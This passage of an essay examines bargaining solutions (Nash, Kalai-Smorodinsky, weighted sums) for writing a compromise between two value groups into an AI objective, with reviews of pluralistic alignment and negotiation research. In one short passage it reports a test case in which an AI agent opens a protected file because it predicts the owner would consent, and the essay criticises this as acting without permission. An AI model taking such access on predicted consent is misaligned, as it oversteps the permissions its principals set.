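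The Nash solution also has some support as a prediction of what bargainers would agree to. Kıbrıs reports that when two people take turns making offers, their predicted deal approaches the Nash solution as both become more patient. Equally patient groups that bargained for themselves might therefore end up near 70 and 76.7 anyway. That gives them little reason to reject the Nash solution in advance, but it doesn't show that the result is fair.

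### Harsanyi's argument for adding up scores

The strongest argument for a sum is in Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Suppose that each person ranks risky prospects according to expected utility theory, and that society does too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

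The product of gains violates these conditions. Suppose one package raises A by 10 and B by 40, and another raises A by 40 and B by 10. Both products are 400, so the Nash solution ranks the packages equally. A coin toss between them gives each side an expected gain of 25, for a product of 625, so the Nash solution ranks the toss above either package. An agent that maximises expected utility would never prefer a coin toss between two equally good options to the options themselves. Some people think a coin toss is fairer than picking a winner, which gives them a reason to reject Harsanyi's conditions.

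The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares the result to a vote in which some people's votes count for more than others'. For A and B, the weights largely determine which package is chosen. If A's points count for more than 1.33 times B's, the package with the largest weighted sum gives A religious observance as well as animals. If they count for more than 1.5 times B's, A gets privacy too, and B's score falls to 40. At exactly 1.33, every way of sharing religious observance has the same weighted sum, so the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains packages all tie for the largest sum.

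Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who has an equal chance of being put in any person's place. That person would want the highest average utility. But an average needs a common scale for everyone's utility, which is in dispute.

A score of 40 would leave B worse off than the 50 it would get with no deal. This can happen because the sum doesn't account for the fallback. The designers could prevent it by considering only packages that give both groups at least 50. If A's points counted double, the largest weighted sum among those packages would give A 88.3 and B exactly 50, so A would get all the benefit of the agreement.

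### Which rules need comparisons between people

Doubling A's points while leaving B's alone shows which rules depend on comparing the two groups' points. The table gives the results in the original points.

| Rule | Points count equally | A's points count double |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | A 60, B 90 | A 95, B 40 |
| Nash | A 70, B 76.7 | A 70, B 76.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | A 72.0, B 74.0 | A 72.0, B 74.0 |
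| Equal gains | A 72.9, B 72.9 | A 66, B 82 |

Maximizing the sum gives A more because each of A's points now adds more to the total. The equal-gains rule gives A less because A needs fewer points to gain as much as B. So people could agree that A cares twice as much and still disagree about whether A should therefore get more or less.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions avoid this dispute because they don't depend on how much each group cares overall. That is a great advantage if nobody can compare how much the groups care, but a serious fault if one group has far more at stake. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, gives an extreme example. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for one cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Both solutions give each of them 50 tokens, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million.

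Both can do better if Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions then give each of them $500 million. This matches Nash's 1950 result that two bargainers who can pay each other, and who value money at a constant rate, should make equal money profits. Bob can offer a price that Alice is happy to accept, which shows that the tokens are worth more to him.

A reader of the post objected that an equal division gives Bob no credit for being able to get more for the tokens. The post's author replied that Bob had this ability by luck, and that if he had paid to acquire it, he should recover the cost before they divided the rest. The reader and the author disagreed about what fairness required even with money available.

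### Why the Nash solution gives cautious parties less

In Nash's theory, the scores come from the gambles people would accept. A's 60 points on animals mean that A is indifferent between winning only the animal question and a 60 percent chance of winning all four questions. A more cautious group with the same moral views might insist on a 70 percent chance. The scores therefore reflect both how much people care and how willing they are to take risks.

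To see the effect of caution, suppose two sides are dividing something and neither gets anything without a deal. One side values a share *x* at *x*. The other gets the rest and values it at √(1 − *x*), so it would accept a quarter for certain in place of an even chance of everything or nothing. The Nash solution maximises *x*√(1 − *x*), or equivalently its square, *x*² − *x*³. The slope of the square is 2*x* − 3*x*², which is zero when *x* is two-thirds. The cautious side therefore gets a third, but would get half if it valued its share as the other side does.

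Kıbrıs applies this division to a country negotiating to join the European Union. The country wants to keep a high tariff on European goods, and the EU wants a low one. If the country becomes more cautious, the Nash solution lowers the tariff from half the highest rate to a third of it.

The cautious side does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules, which give it 38 percent, and worse under the largest-sum rule, which gives it 25 percent. A group that is cautious because it is poor or has suffered before would have good reason to object to any of these results.

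A cautious side could also pretend to be bold. Kıbrıs notes that under the Nash solution, when each side knows which outcomes the other prefers but not how cautious the other is, each does best by claiming to be as bold as it can. When they are dividing a single good, they then split it equally, so lying can remove the penalty for caution.

### Bargaining between moral theories

The Nash solution treats the two sides equally, but groups may differ in size, and a person may find one moral theory more plausible than another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version that raises each theory's gain to the power of its probability before multiplying. If A had 60 percent of the weight and B had 40 percent, with the fallback still at 50 each, A would score 74 and B would score 71.3.

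Splitting a party into identical parts, such as A into two groups with 30 percent each, doesn't change the result, because the powers add up. If every party counted equally instead, splitting A in two would square A's gain in the product and raise A's score from 70 to 75.6.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that when a good compromise exists, the weights may hardly matter. Suppose one option is worth 1 under one theory and 0 under another, a second option is worth the reverse, and a compromise is worth 0.7 under both. If the fallback is worth 0 under both theories, the Nash solution is the compromise whenever each theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Parties could therefore agree on the compromise even if they disagreed about the exact weights.

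However, the approach has a problem with the size of the decision. In one example, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die. She also has to give $1 million either to preventing human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She finds a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory equally plausible. Under the utilitarian theory, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, and preventing extinction is much better than helping the homeless. Under the common-sense theory, not killing is much better, and helping the homeless is slightly better.

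If Jenny makes the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average result scores 0 under both theories. If she considers the decisions together, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 under both.

This is logrolling between theories, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count it against the Nash solution that its answer depends on which questions are decided together. They argue that nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once, and that any smaller bundle seems arbitrary. A sum gives the same answer whether the designers take the questions together or one at a time. With the Nash solution, leaving growth off the list would change who gets what on the other questions.

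Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the Nash solution treats risk. They imagine a donor, James, who can't decide whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and wants to divide his money between them. If the two theories are equally plausible and returns to spending are steady, the solution recommends an equal division, but it ranks a coin toss for the whole sum just as highly. Most people who like to divide their donations would not consider the two equally good. For A and B, the solution likewise ranks a policy on religious observance that is two-thirds of the way towards A no higher than a two-thirds chance of giving A complete control over that policy.

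They tentatively conclude that a form of weighted sum works better than bargaining for a person in moral doubt. This doesn't settle what would work for A and B, because a person who gives one moral theory less than its fallback wrongs nobody, while B's members would have to live under a package that gave B less than its fallback.

### Fair decisions on questions with no halfway answer

Lotteries and partial shares may be unacceptable on some questions. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, study how fair a group can be when it must choose one option on every question. They start with a couple, Alice and Bob, choosing a restaurant and a film. Neither can be happy with every choice, but each can be happy with one.

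Conitzer and colleagues' basic standard is the proportional share. With *n* people, each should get at least 1/*n* of what they would get by deciding everything. For A and B that is 50 points each. No method can always achieve this, because if there is only one question, with two options, someone may get nothing. They therefore consider weaker guarantees. One requires that each person could reach their proportional share if the group changed its decision on a single question. Another is the round-robin share, which is what a person is sure to get by going last when people take turns deciding one question each.

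A's points in descending order are 60, 20, 15 and 5. If A goes last, B might take animals and then religious observance, leaving A with 20 and 5, so A's round-robin share is 25. By the same reasoning, B's is 40. Both do much better when they actually take turns. If B goes first, it takes growth and privacy, A takes animals and religious observance, and B scores 70 and A scores 75. If A goes first, A scores 80 and B scores 60.

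Taking turns is quick and meets both guarantees, but it can miss compromises. Suppose two people have two questions to settle. On each question, each person's favourite option is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other, while a compromise is worth two-thirds to both. Taking turns gives each person a total of 1, but choosing both compromises would give each 1.33.

| Method | Always efficient | Proportional share after changing one question | Round-robin share |
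|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of scores | yes | always | at least 1/*n* of it |
| Best result for the worst-off | yes | at least half | always |
| Taking turns | no | always | always |

Conitzer and colleagues don't know whether any method can provide all three. Their version of the Nash solution multiplies total scores rather than gains over a fallback, which changes the result for A and B. If the groups can't share any question, scores of 60 and 90 give the largest product, 5,400, compared with 5,250 for 75 and 70. With a fallback of 50 each, the product of gains is larger for 75 and 70 (500, compared with 400), so A gets religious observance.

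The method that does best for the worst-off person also depends on how the designers scale the scores. With the groups' points, it picks 75 and 70. But its guarantee about the round-robin share requires the designers to rescale the scores so that each person's round-robin share equals 1. After that rescaling, it picks 60 and 90.

If the group can use lotteries or divide every question, choosing the package with the largest product of scores gives everyone their full proportional share. We can see why by replacing each question with a thousand small copies. Changing the decision on one copy makes almost no difference, so anyone guaranteed their share after one such change almost gets it without the change.

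These guarantees offer little protection when there are more people than questions. With 70 questions and a million people, someone who goes last never gets a turn, so their round-robin share is zero. Almost any outcome also satisfies the guarantee about changing one question, because winning their favourite question alone would give almost anyone far more than a millionth of their points. For an AI that serves billions, the guarantees protect people only if they fall into a fairly small number of large groups.

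Finding the best package can also take too long. Conitzer and colleagues prove that finding an efficient package that gives everyone their round-robin share is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Computing the largest product is also NP-hard. Taking turns is still fast, and *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) gives a version in which decisions may harm people as well as benefit them. This version uses the difference between a person's best and worst result on each question, so someone who fears a terrible policy can use a turn to prevent it, even if they have little to gain from the alternative.

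### Whether choosing a rule brings the disagreement back

If the fallback is an even split, A will prefer the equal-gains rule, followed by Kalai-Smorodinsky, Nash and the largest sum. B will prefer them in the opposite order. B can argue that the total benefit is what matters, and A can reply that neither group deserves to gain more than the other. The groups now seem to need a moral agreement before they can trade, even though trade was supposed to help people who disagree about morality. They could bargain over the rule, but that bargain would need a rule too. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, which proposes internal bargaining for people in moral doubt, lists this regress among its open problems.

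One attempt to stop the regress is a game that Van Damme devised in 1986 and Kıbrıs describes. Each party names a rule, and the game removes any package that would give a party more than its own rule would. If the two rules disagree, the parties apply them again to the packages that remain. Suppose A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash. A's demand starts at 72.0 and falls to 71.0, 70.5 and 70.2 in later rounds, approaching the Nash solution's 70. B's demand never changes, because removing packages that the Nash solution didn't choose has no effect on it. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name the Nash solution from the start. But A could fairly object that the game favours a rule that ignores lost options, which is the property in dispute.

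Tomasik doubts that fairness can settle which package to choose. He thinks compromises inevitably reflect power, and that a small movement that expects to grow should be wary of making a deal too early, like the founders of a promising company who receive an offer to buy it. This view may predict which deals will last, but it gives the weaker side no reason to think a deal is fair.

A better reply is that the groups have much less to fight over when they choose a rule than when they choose policies. With an even split as the fallback, A's score varies by only 2.9 points between the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules. If the groups can't agree on any of these rules, A loses at least 20 points and B at least 22.9, so either group would be foolish to give up a deal over such a small difference. Maximizing the sum of the scores gives a result further from the others, but it also requires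 the groups to agree on how their points compare.

The differences can be larger. If the fallback is the status quo, worth 17.5 to A and 75 to B, the Nash solution and the largest sum both give A 60, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A 55.7, and equal gains gives A 36.4. This fallback also reverses A's order of preference among the rules.

The reversal makes agreement easier if the groups choose a rule early. Before they know the fallback and the final list of questions, neither can be sure which rule will favour it, so both have reason to judge the rules on their merits. A cautious group can already see, though, that the Nash solution will put it at some disadvantage. The groups will also need some shared idea of a fair division, but people who disagree completely about how to treat animals may still agree that two groups of equal size should gain equally from a deal.

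## Writing the deal into an AI and keeping it over time

Once A and B have chosen a package, a developer has to turn it into an objective that an AI can follow for years, including in situations that neither group discussed. One way is to give each group a fixed weight and have the AI maximise the weighted sum of their scores, following Harsanyi's theorem. However, fixed weights miss some good deals if the groups disagree about facts as well as values.

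### When the parties expect different things

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27. A robot that puts fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's values can't do this. Whatever the colour, it splits the cake if each person has more than a third of the weight, and otherwise gives the whole cake to the person with more weight.

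Critch proves that an efficient policy must always choose the action that maximises

*w*(A) × *P*(A) × *E*(A) + *w*(B) × *P*(B) × *E*(B)

Here *w* is a party's starting weight, *P* is the probability the party's beliefs assigned to everything the AI has observed so far, and *E* is the score the party would now expect from the action. So the AI uses each party's own beliefs to judge an action's worth to that party, and it gives more weight to the party that better predicted what the AI observed. If both parties have the same beliefs, *P* is the same for both and Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough.

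Suppose A and B start with equal weights but disagree about whether astronomers will find life on another planet by 2040. A thinks the chance is 90 percent and B thinks it is 10 percent. If astronomers find life, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. A wins all four questions, even growth, where A's 5 points now count as 45 against B's 40. If astronomers find nothing, B wins all four, including the decision on animals.

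The table compares this bet with the package worth 75 and 70, and with a limited bet in which neither group can fall below the 50 points it would get from an even split. Each group's expected score is based on its own beliefs.

| Arrangement | Life found | No life found | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | A 75, B 70 | A 75, B 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Full bet | A 100, B 0 | A 0, B 100 | 90 | 90 |
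| Limited bet | A 88.3, B 50 | A 50, B 91.7 | 84.5 | 87.5 |

Smaller disagreements have smaller effects. If A thought the chance of astronomers finding life was 60 percent and B thought it was 40 percent, the weights would move only to 3 to 2. A would win religious observance if they did and B would win it otherwise, while A kept animals and B kept growth. If A won, the two sides would be tied on privacy, so B could keep that too. A would expect 69 and B 82, whereas without a bet, a package worth 69 to A is worth only 78 to B.

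Over a long period, however, small disagreements compound, because the AI multiplies the weights again after every observation. Suppose A and B disagree in this way about 100 separate events, and 60 of them happen. A's weight is then about 3,300 times B's. How much B loses depends on its values. If the groups were dividing resources and both had logarithmic values, they would receive shares in proportion to their weights, so a ratio of 9 to 1 would still leave B with a tenth of the resources.

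### After one side loses the bet

If astronomers find life, B goes from expecting 90 points to having none. B's members agreed to this in advance, but they would now have a strong reason to stop the AI if they could. The deal is also worth less to the winner if the loser will try to break it. Critch's proof doesn't address this problem, because it concerns only what the parties want when they sign. The rule also doesn't guarantee that both parties expect to do at least as well as their fallbacks, and Critch lists this first among the problems still to solve.

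In this example, the limited bet remedies the problem while lowering A's expected score by only 5.5 points and B's by 2.5. The loser still gets as much as it would from an even split.

It is less clear that the groups should bet at all. Each expects 90 points from the full bet, but their scores will total 100 whatever astronomers find, compared with 145 without the bet. The groups can't both be right about the odds. On average, the bet gives A more than 75 points only if the chance of finding life is above 75 percent, and gives B more than 70 only if that chance is below 30 percent. A stricter standard would count a bet as a gain from trade only if both sides could expect to benefit under the same estimate of that chance. By that standard, A and B should keep the package worth 75 to A and 70 to B.

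The case for allowing the bet is that each group is entitled to act on its own judgement, and a designer who forbids the bet overrules both. Ordinary business deals, such as the company sale with a further payment that depends on success, also rely on different expectations. But unlike the bet between A and B, that sale may benefit both sides even if they agree about the company's prospects, because the buyer may have more use for the company.

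The shifting weights also give better forecasters more influence over moral questions. If A was better than B at predicting that life would be found on another planet, finding it would give A more say over how the AI treats farm animals, even though the discovery has no bearing on that question. Critch admits that this is somewhat counterintuitive, but explains that the AI behaves as if either A is right about both facts and values or B is, so evidence for A's facts counts as evidence for A's values. Critch suggests that people who feel they have discovered a moral truth by observing the world might be reasoning in a similar way.

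The proof assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should learn from him instead of betting against him, and might give up some of her weight for the information. The parties might also misreport their beliefs to get better terms. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that people with superintelligent advisers will seldom disagree about the future, there will be less to bet on, and fixed weights will be nearly efficient.

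### Training on several sets of values

Researchers have begun to train AI systems on objectives taken from bargaining theory. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high reward, which is normally a single number. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions as three ways to turn several rewards into one, measured from a reference point that serves as the fallback.

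*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) is an early attempt in which the parties are moral theories that vote on what an agent does. Each theory has one budget for a whole series of decisions, and each vote uses up some of it, as in quadratic voting. If a theory's votes have to reflect its real preferences, its best strategy is to scale them up until they use the whole budget. Every theory's votes then have the same average variance, which is the equal-variance rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favoured. A theory also casts its largest votes on the decisions where it has the most at stake, so it can trade influence over one decision for influence over a later one. The derivation of the equal-variance rule assumes that the agent's choices don't affect which decisions come next, which would rarely be true of a powerful AI.

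Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply the idea to RLHF, with people or groups of people as the parties. Suppose half of users value answers X, Y and Z at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If a developer pools everyone's choices, they cancel out and the data don't show that Y is the compromise. Zhong and colleagues instead keep a record of which party made each choice and estimate a separate reward model for each party. They then look for the policy with the highest value of

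(*V*₁ × *V*₂ × … × *V*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

where *m* is the number of parties and each *V* is the average reward that one party gets from the model's answers. This picks Y, since X and Z are each worth nothing to half of users. Because the estimated rewards may be wrong, the method judges each policy by the least favourable rewards that are still consistent with the data.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, without training a language model. The simulation had 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible answers to each prompt. The parties fell into three clusters with different preferences, and the minimum number of comparisons each party made varied from 150 to 3,000. Over 100 repetitions at each sample size, the method came closer to the best possible result than either pooling everyone's choices or learning about each party in isolation. Pooling remained far from the best result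 however much data it had. Learning in isolation improved with more data but remained less accurate than the method, because it couldn't use what the parties had in common.

Zhong and colleagues multiply total rewards instead of gains over a fallback. To keep every reward positive, they add the same constant to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which answers people choose, so no amount of data can reveal the right value, but they note that it can change which policy scores highest. For example, if the software subtracts the fallback of 50 from each group's score before multiplying, A gets 70 and B gets 76.7. If it adds 30 or more to each score instead, A gets 60 and B gets 90, the same as under the largest-sum rule. A developer who adds a large constant for mathematical convenience therefore chooses a different bargaining solution, perhaps without noticing.

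Later work has built on this method. According to Zhong and colleagues, Xiong and Singh (2025) made such objectives more efficient to optimise, and Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced fixed parties with preferences that vary by user and context. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, finds that these methods improve fairness and stop one group from dominating, but that their behaviour depends strongly on the welfare function the developer picks.

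*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows the language of negotiation, but the players are qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour rather than people. Ordinary training on several qualities can get stuck at a mediocre compromise, where every change that improves one quality makes another worse. Their method partly ignores a loss in one quality if the others gain enough, in the hope of reaching a better balance later. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to be helpful and harmless, and another language model rated its answers 7.49 on average. The best competing method that balanced the two qualities scored 7.03, and the better of two models trained on a single quality scored 7.13.

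The players in this method are objectives such as helpfulness, so no player can object when its score falls for a while. If the players were groups like A and B, a coalition could use the same method to impose losses on outsiders, with no guarantee that the outsiders would ever recover those losses.

The setup in *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a dispute between people. Two copies of a language model receive opposing personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the highest quality, and have up to seven rounds to agree on how to handle a dilemma. Training used 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of personas. With training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 percent, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A judge model preferred the trained model's resolutions to the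 original model's in 63 percent of the comparisons where it gave a consistent verdict.

But the reward came from another language model, which scored each agreement by how far it promoted "Collective Agency", a mixture of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality that the researchers had chosen in advance. The score didn't measure how much either persona gained. Failure to agree scored zero, which created a strong incentive to settle. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise, the same weakness that led considerate human negotiators to stop at an even split.

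### Simulating an agreement

Training fixes an objective in advance, but an AI will often meet cases the parties never considered. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI should then work out what the people concerned would agree to. Contractualism is the view that people should live by principles they could agree on under fair conditions. "Resource rational" means the AI puts in only as much effort as the case deserves. It might apply a rule that summarises earlier agreements, consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, simulate a negotiation between the people concerned, or ask them to negotiate.

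In the formal version, the AI picks the method with the highest expected value of the Nash product minus the method's cost. Suppose an AI's rule for A and B is the simple trade, worth 77.5 to A and 65 to B. Their gains over an even split are 27.5 and 15, for a product of about 413. A simulated negotiation that reached the Nash solution would produce gains of 20 and 26.7, for a product of 533. The simulation is better if its cost exceeds the rule's by less than about 121.

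But those 121 units have no clear meaning. If A's points counted double, the Nash solution would stay the same, but both products would double, so the AI should be willing to spend twice as much on the simulation. Subtracting a cost brings back the problem of scale that the Nash solution was supposed to avoid.

Levine and colleagues tested four ways of prompting language models on 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In one case, an AI agent had to decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner, a research collaborator, was out of reach. In the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. Models that followed rules did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most text. When the prompt told models to choose between the two methods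 based on the stakes and how unusual the case was, they kept most of that accuracy and wrote less. The benefit was clearest for the smallest model, o4-mini.

The researchers decided the right answers themselves, so the test shows that models can reproduce the researchers' view of what people would agree to. The cases were also easier than a dispute between A and B, because breaking the rules was in everyone's interest. In practice, an AI that opens a protected file because it predicts the owner would consent is acting without permission, which the owner might have refused.

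Simulations may also copy the unfairness of real negotiations. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) warns that models trained on human bargaining dialogues learn the power imbalances and biases in those dialogues. If B's members have usually had to accept poor terms, an accurate simulation would predict that they will do so again. Levine and colleagues recommend real negotiation for new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. Choosing a powerful AI's values fits this description well.

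### Many systems with separate rules

Perhaps people should bargain over many sets of norms rather than a single objective. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) envisage many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its role. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others.

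They give several reasons why this may be more practical than one AI that maximises everyone's combined preferences. No computer could calculate the best plan for the whole world, and no developer with investors and a government to answer to would build a perfectly impartial AI. Trying to build one would also concentrate enormous power, probably in the hands of people who preferred their own values. People can agree on rules for a role more easily than on how to rank every possible future. If they can't agree, they can often run separate systems, and disagreement becomes dangerous only when one group's system seriously harms others.

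This plan makes logrolling harder, just as a separate parliament for each question would. If one body negotiates the rules for AI systems on farms and another negotiates the rules for systems that manage investment, each would probably settle on something near an even split, and A and B would get 50 points each instead of 75 and 70. Some questions also don't belong to any one role, such as the speed of economic growth, which depends on thousands of systems together. One possible compromise is to negotiate the main trades once, across all roles, and leave the details to each role's body.

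### How developers set values now

Leading developers mostly write down the values they want their models to have in ordinary language. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call this "values-as-text" and give Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples. In Constitutional AI, as Levine and colleagues describe it, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. The developer trains the model on the revised answers, then trains it further with a reward model trained on AI judgements of how well answers fit the principles. In deliberative alignment, a related method, the model learns to reason about written guidelines before it answers. The 2026 constitution for Anthropic's Claude models lists five people and the company as its authors.

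None of these methods requires groups with different values to bargain with each other. The developer decides what the text says, and the public at most advises. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, voters couldn't concede one statement in return for another.

Even if A and B reached a deal, a short text might not preserve it. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI that must "be helpful" to a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and the text doesn't settle which is right. If the developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model might start refusing all medical questions.

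A specification that contained only "protect animals and support growth" would have the same weakness. If a new kind of farm would bring both faster growth and more suffering, A and B would each read the sentence in their own favour. A better text could record that A gave up its say on growth in exchange for deciding about animals, and what should happen when the two overlap. The AI could then tell that the new farm falls under A's part of the deal.

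### Keeping and changing the deal

A written deal is secure only if neither side can change the AI alone. If B's engineers control the computers, they can retrain the model after A has made its concessions. The groups could require both sides' approval for any change to the model, but then either could block urgent repairs. The deal is also more secure if both sides receive their benefits at the same time. If A gets its animal policy immediately but B has to wait ten years for faster growth, A will have little reason to keep its side of the bargain by then.

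Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that good institutions keep people cooperating by making them worse off if they withdraw, and that AI systems could help enforce the norms they follow. Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI negotiators could make commitments about their values, which would cover more situations than a detailed contract, and that outside institutions could enforce the resulting agreements. They list detecting a negotiator that falsely claims to be principled as an unsolved problem. The enforcer also needs enough power to overrule both parties, so A and B would have to agree on who controls it.

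A deal that nobody can change will eventually stop matching what the groups want. Suppose the groups adopt the package worth 75 and 70, in which A decides on animals and religious observance. Years later, A's members care mostly about growth, and put 5 points on animals, 20 on privacy, 15 on religious observance and 60 on growth. The deal is now worth only 20 to them. If B's priorities haven't changed, B will give up at most three-quarters of the decision on growth in return for both of A's decisions. That would bring A to 45, which is less than the 50 points it would get from an even split.

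If the groups instead agreed to start again from an even split every 20 years, A would be sure of at least 50. But B would lose the protection it had bargained for, and both groups would invest less in a bargain that might soon end. Regular resets would also limit bets, because the loser would bear the loss only until the next reset. As a compromise, the groups could allow changes whenever both consent, and reset only if one group has fallen far below its original fallback.

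Formal renegotiation may also be too slow. Edelman and colleagues note that democratic decisions take years or decades, while an AI working for a powerful company might obtain permits for a project that displaces thousands of people before they can respond. They propose AI representatives that know what people value and can negotiate for them as quickly as other AI systems act. Levine and colleagues would have an AI update its own rules by simulating a new agreement when circumstances change. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m., but the reason for the ban no longer applies if every neighbour consents to a New Year's party. The neighbours in this example have actually agreed, whereas an AI that rewrites A and B's bargain because it predicts they would agree has not asked them.

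People born after the deal had no chance to agree to it. If B lost its bet in 2040, a child born to B's members in 2050 would live under an AI that gives A nine times as much weight as B. The parties could give each new person a share of the influence, but groups could then gain power by having more children. If digital minds counted as people, a group could gain power much faster by copying them.

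Alternatively, the original deal could include a representative for future people, like the third party for animals, although the living would have to choose that representative and guess what future people will want. The parties could also leave some questions for later generations to decide. This works for the level of privacy, which people can change in either direction, but not for irreversible decisions, such as letting a species die out. To keep those options open, A and B would have to give up some of their potential gains for people who can offer them nothing in return.

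## Values that people refuse to trade

The packages so far depend on the assumption that enough of one thing makes up for less of another. A puts 60 points on animals and 20 on privacy, so it should value the whole decision on privacy as much as a third of the decision on animals. But some members of A may refuse to give up any part of the decision on animals, whatever they would get in return, and may resent the offer.

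Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade "sacred values", whether or not they are religious. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off breaks this rule, for instance by putting a price on a sacred value. In two of the paper's experiments, people responded to taboo trade-offs with outrage and with "moral cleansing", reaffirming their own values after contact with a forbidden idea. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) describes one of the comparisons. People who thought about a trade in human body parts were angrier than people who thought about paying a cleaner. They also judged anyone who would allow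 the trade more harshly and were more willing to cut off contact with that person.

Asking A's members to divide 100 points between animals and growth already requires them to make a forbidden comparison. Some might refuse, and others might put all 100 points on animals in protest. With an even split as the fallback, the Nash solution would then give A only the decision on animals. By A's real priorities, that is worth 60 points, compared with the 70 it would get by reporting those priorities accurately.

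Comparing such deals to politics can also put people off. In Pelc's first survey, most participants were willing to redirect donations for party politics or reproductive rights. Reading a short explanation of logrolling in Congress made people less willing, although Pelc had expected it to make such deals seem more normal. The effect was strongest among those who judge actions mainly by duties and principles, and absent among those who judge mainly by consequences. When asked for their main reservation, 18 percent of participants in the party version and 29 percent in the reproductive rights version said that the deal would betray their beliefs or that people shouldn't make deals over moral beliefs.

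### Peace deals that money made worse

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond to offers to buy a sacred value in a dispute that shapes their lives. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

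All the participants opposed the compromises. Some also said they would reject any trade over the issue, however much their people gained, and the researchers counted these participants as holding the issue sacred. They made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

The researchers randomly divided each group into thirds. One third judged a basic peace deal, another judged the same deal with an added benefit, and the last judged the basic deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group took part in two such experiments, and the table shows one experiment per group.

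| Group | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
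| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit reduced opposition among participants who merely disliked the compromise, as a bargaining theorist would expect, but it increased anger and support for violent opposition among those who held the issue sacred. In some versions the benefit was a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, and that backfired too.

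The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, although Ginges and colleagues designed them to add nothing material. For example, the settlers' basic deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return would have changed nothing in practice. Yet when the deal included a symbolic concession, the odds that a settler would strongly support violence fell by three-quarters. The odds of intense anger among students fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack. Participants didn't think these deals were more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in the outcome can't explain the change.

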